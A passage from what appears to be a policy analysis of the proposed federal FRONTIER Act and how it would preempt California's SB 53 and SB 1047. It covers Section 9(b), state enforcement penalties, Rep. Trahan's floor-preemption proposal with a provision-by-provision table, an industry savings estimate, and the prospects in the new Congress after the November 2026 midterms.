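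Section 9(b) might also preempt less of a revived SB 1047 than of SB 53. The sponsors chose a bar on state rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports, which closely fits SB 53, California's transparency law. SB 1047's stricter duties to take reasonable care, keep a shutdown capability and withhold a dangerous model fall outside those subjects. A developer could still claim conflict preemption in court, arguing that Congress had given the Commerce Secretary the power to stop a model, with deadlines and hearings, and that a separate state ban interfered with this scheme much as Massachusetts's Burma law had interfered with federal sanctions.

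California would keep a role in enforcement. Its Attorney General could opt in to receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. If Alder were ten days late with its framework, it could owe $10 million, whereas SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The state would have to notify the federal government of its lawsuit and could not sue a company over violations for which the US Attorney General was already suing it.

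### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On 19 November 2026 Trahan released a new summary that changes the bill's approach to "floor preemption". The federal rules would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text was not yet public, so the last column below assumes a court would compare the laws one duty at a time.

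| SB 53 provision | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Floor proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Displaced by the federal one | Could stand for companies that the federal duty misses |
| Transparency report | Displaced where it concerns catastrophic risk | Mostly duplicates the federal report |
| Incident reports within 15 days | Displaced by the 72-hour rule | Gives way, because the federal rule is stricter |
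| Summaries of risks from internal use | Displaced by similar reports to Commerce | Little or no stricter, so probably gives way |
| Whistleblower protection | Stands, as it is outside the three areas | Stands |
| CalCompute planning | Stands | Stands |

The first row depends on how each law measures size. A developer that earns $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI over three years must publish a framework under SB 53 but is too small for the federal requirement. As introduced, the bill would free it from publishing one. If the federal law set only a minimum, California could keep its requirement. The federal test would also cover a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending, which SB 53 treats as a smaller developer.

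The federal rule on incidents is stricter in substance as well as timing. It covers any theft of a frontier model's weights, while SB 53 covers a theft only if it leads to death or injury. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might decide that SB 53 is weaker and displace even the parts of it that are stricter than federal law. The federal statute would have to specify how to compare the laws and who makes the comparison.

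A federal floor would also deny industry much of what it wants from a federal law, because states could exceed the federal rules and developers might still have to follow several different laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* had promised a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told the December panel that the goal was a "harmonized national approach". Alan Butler of EPIC replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave direct contradictions to ordinary conflict preemption. A strong enough federal law would give states less reason to add their own.

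The association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. The estimate is poor evidence for preempting SB 53. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. By the association's count, states enacted 131 of them in 2025, very few of which concern catastrophic risks from frontier models.

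### The new Congress

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a package combining it with the other bills. The November midterms changed the politics of that plan. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

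It is not yet clear who would write the next version. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory risk frameworks for frontier developers, but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

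A federal floor has better prospects in a Democratic House, but Trump would still have to sign it, and his December 2025 order calls for a national framework that forbids conflicting state laws. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.
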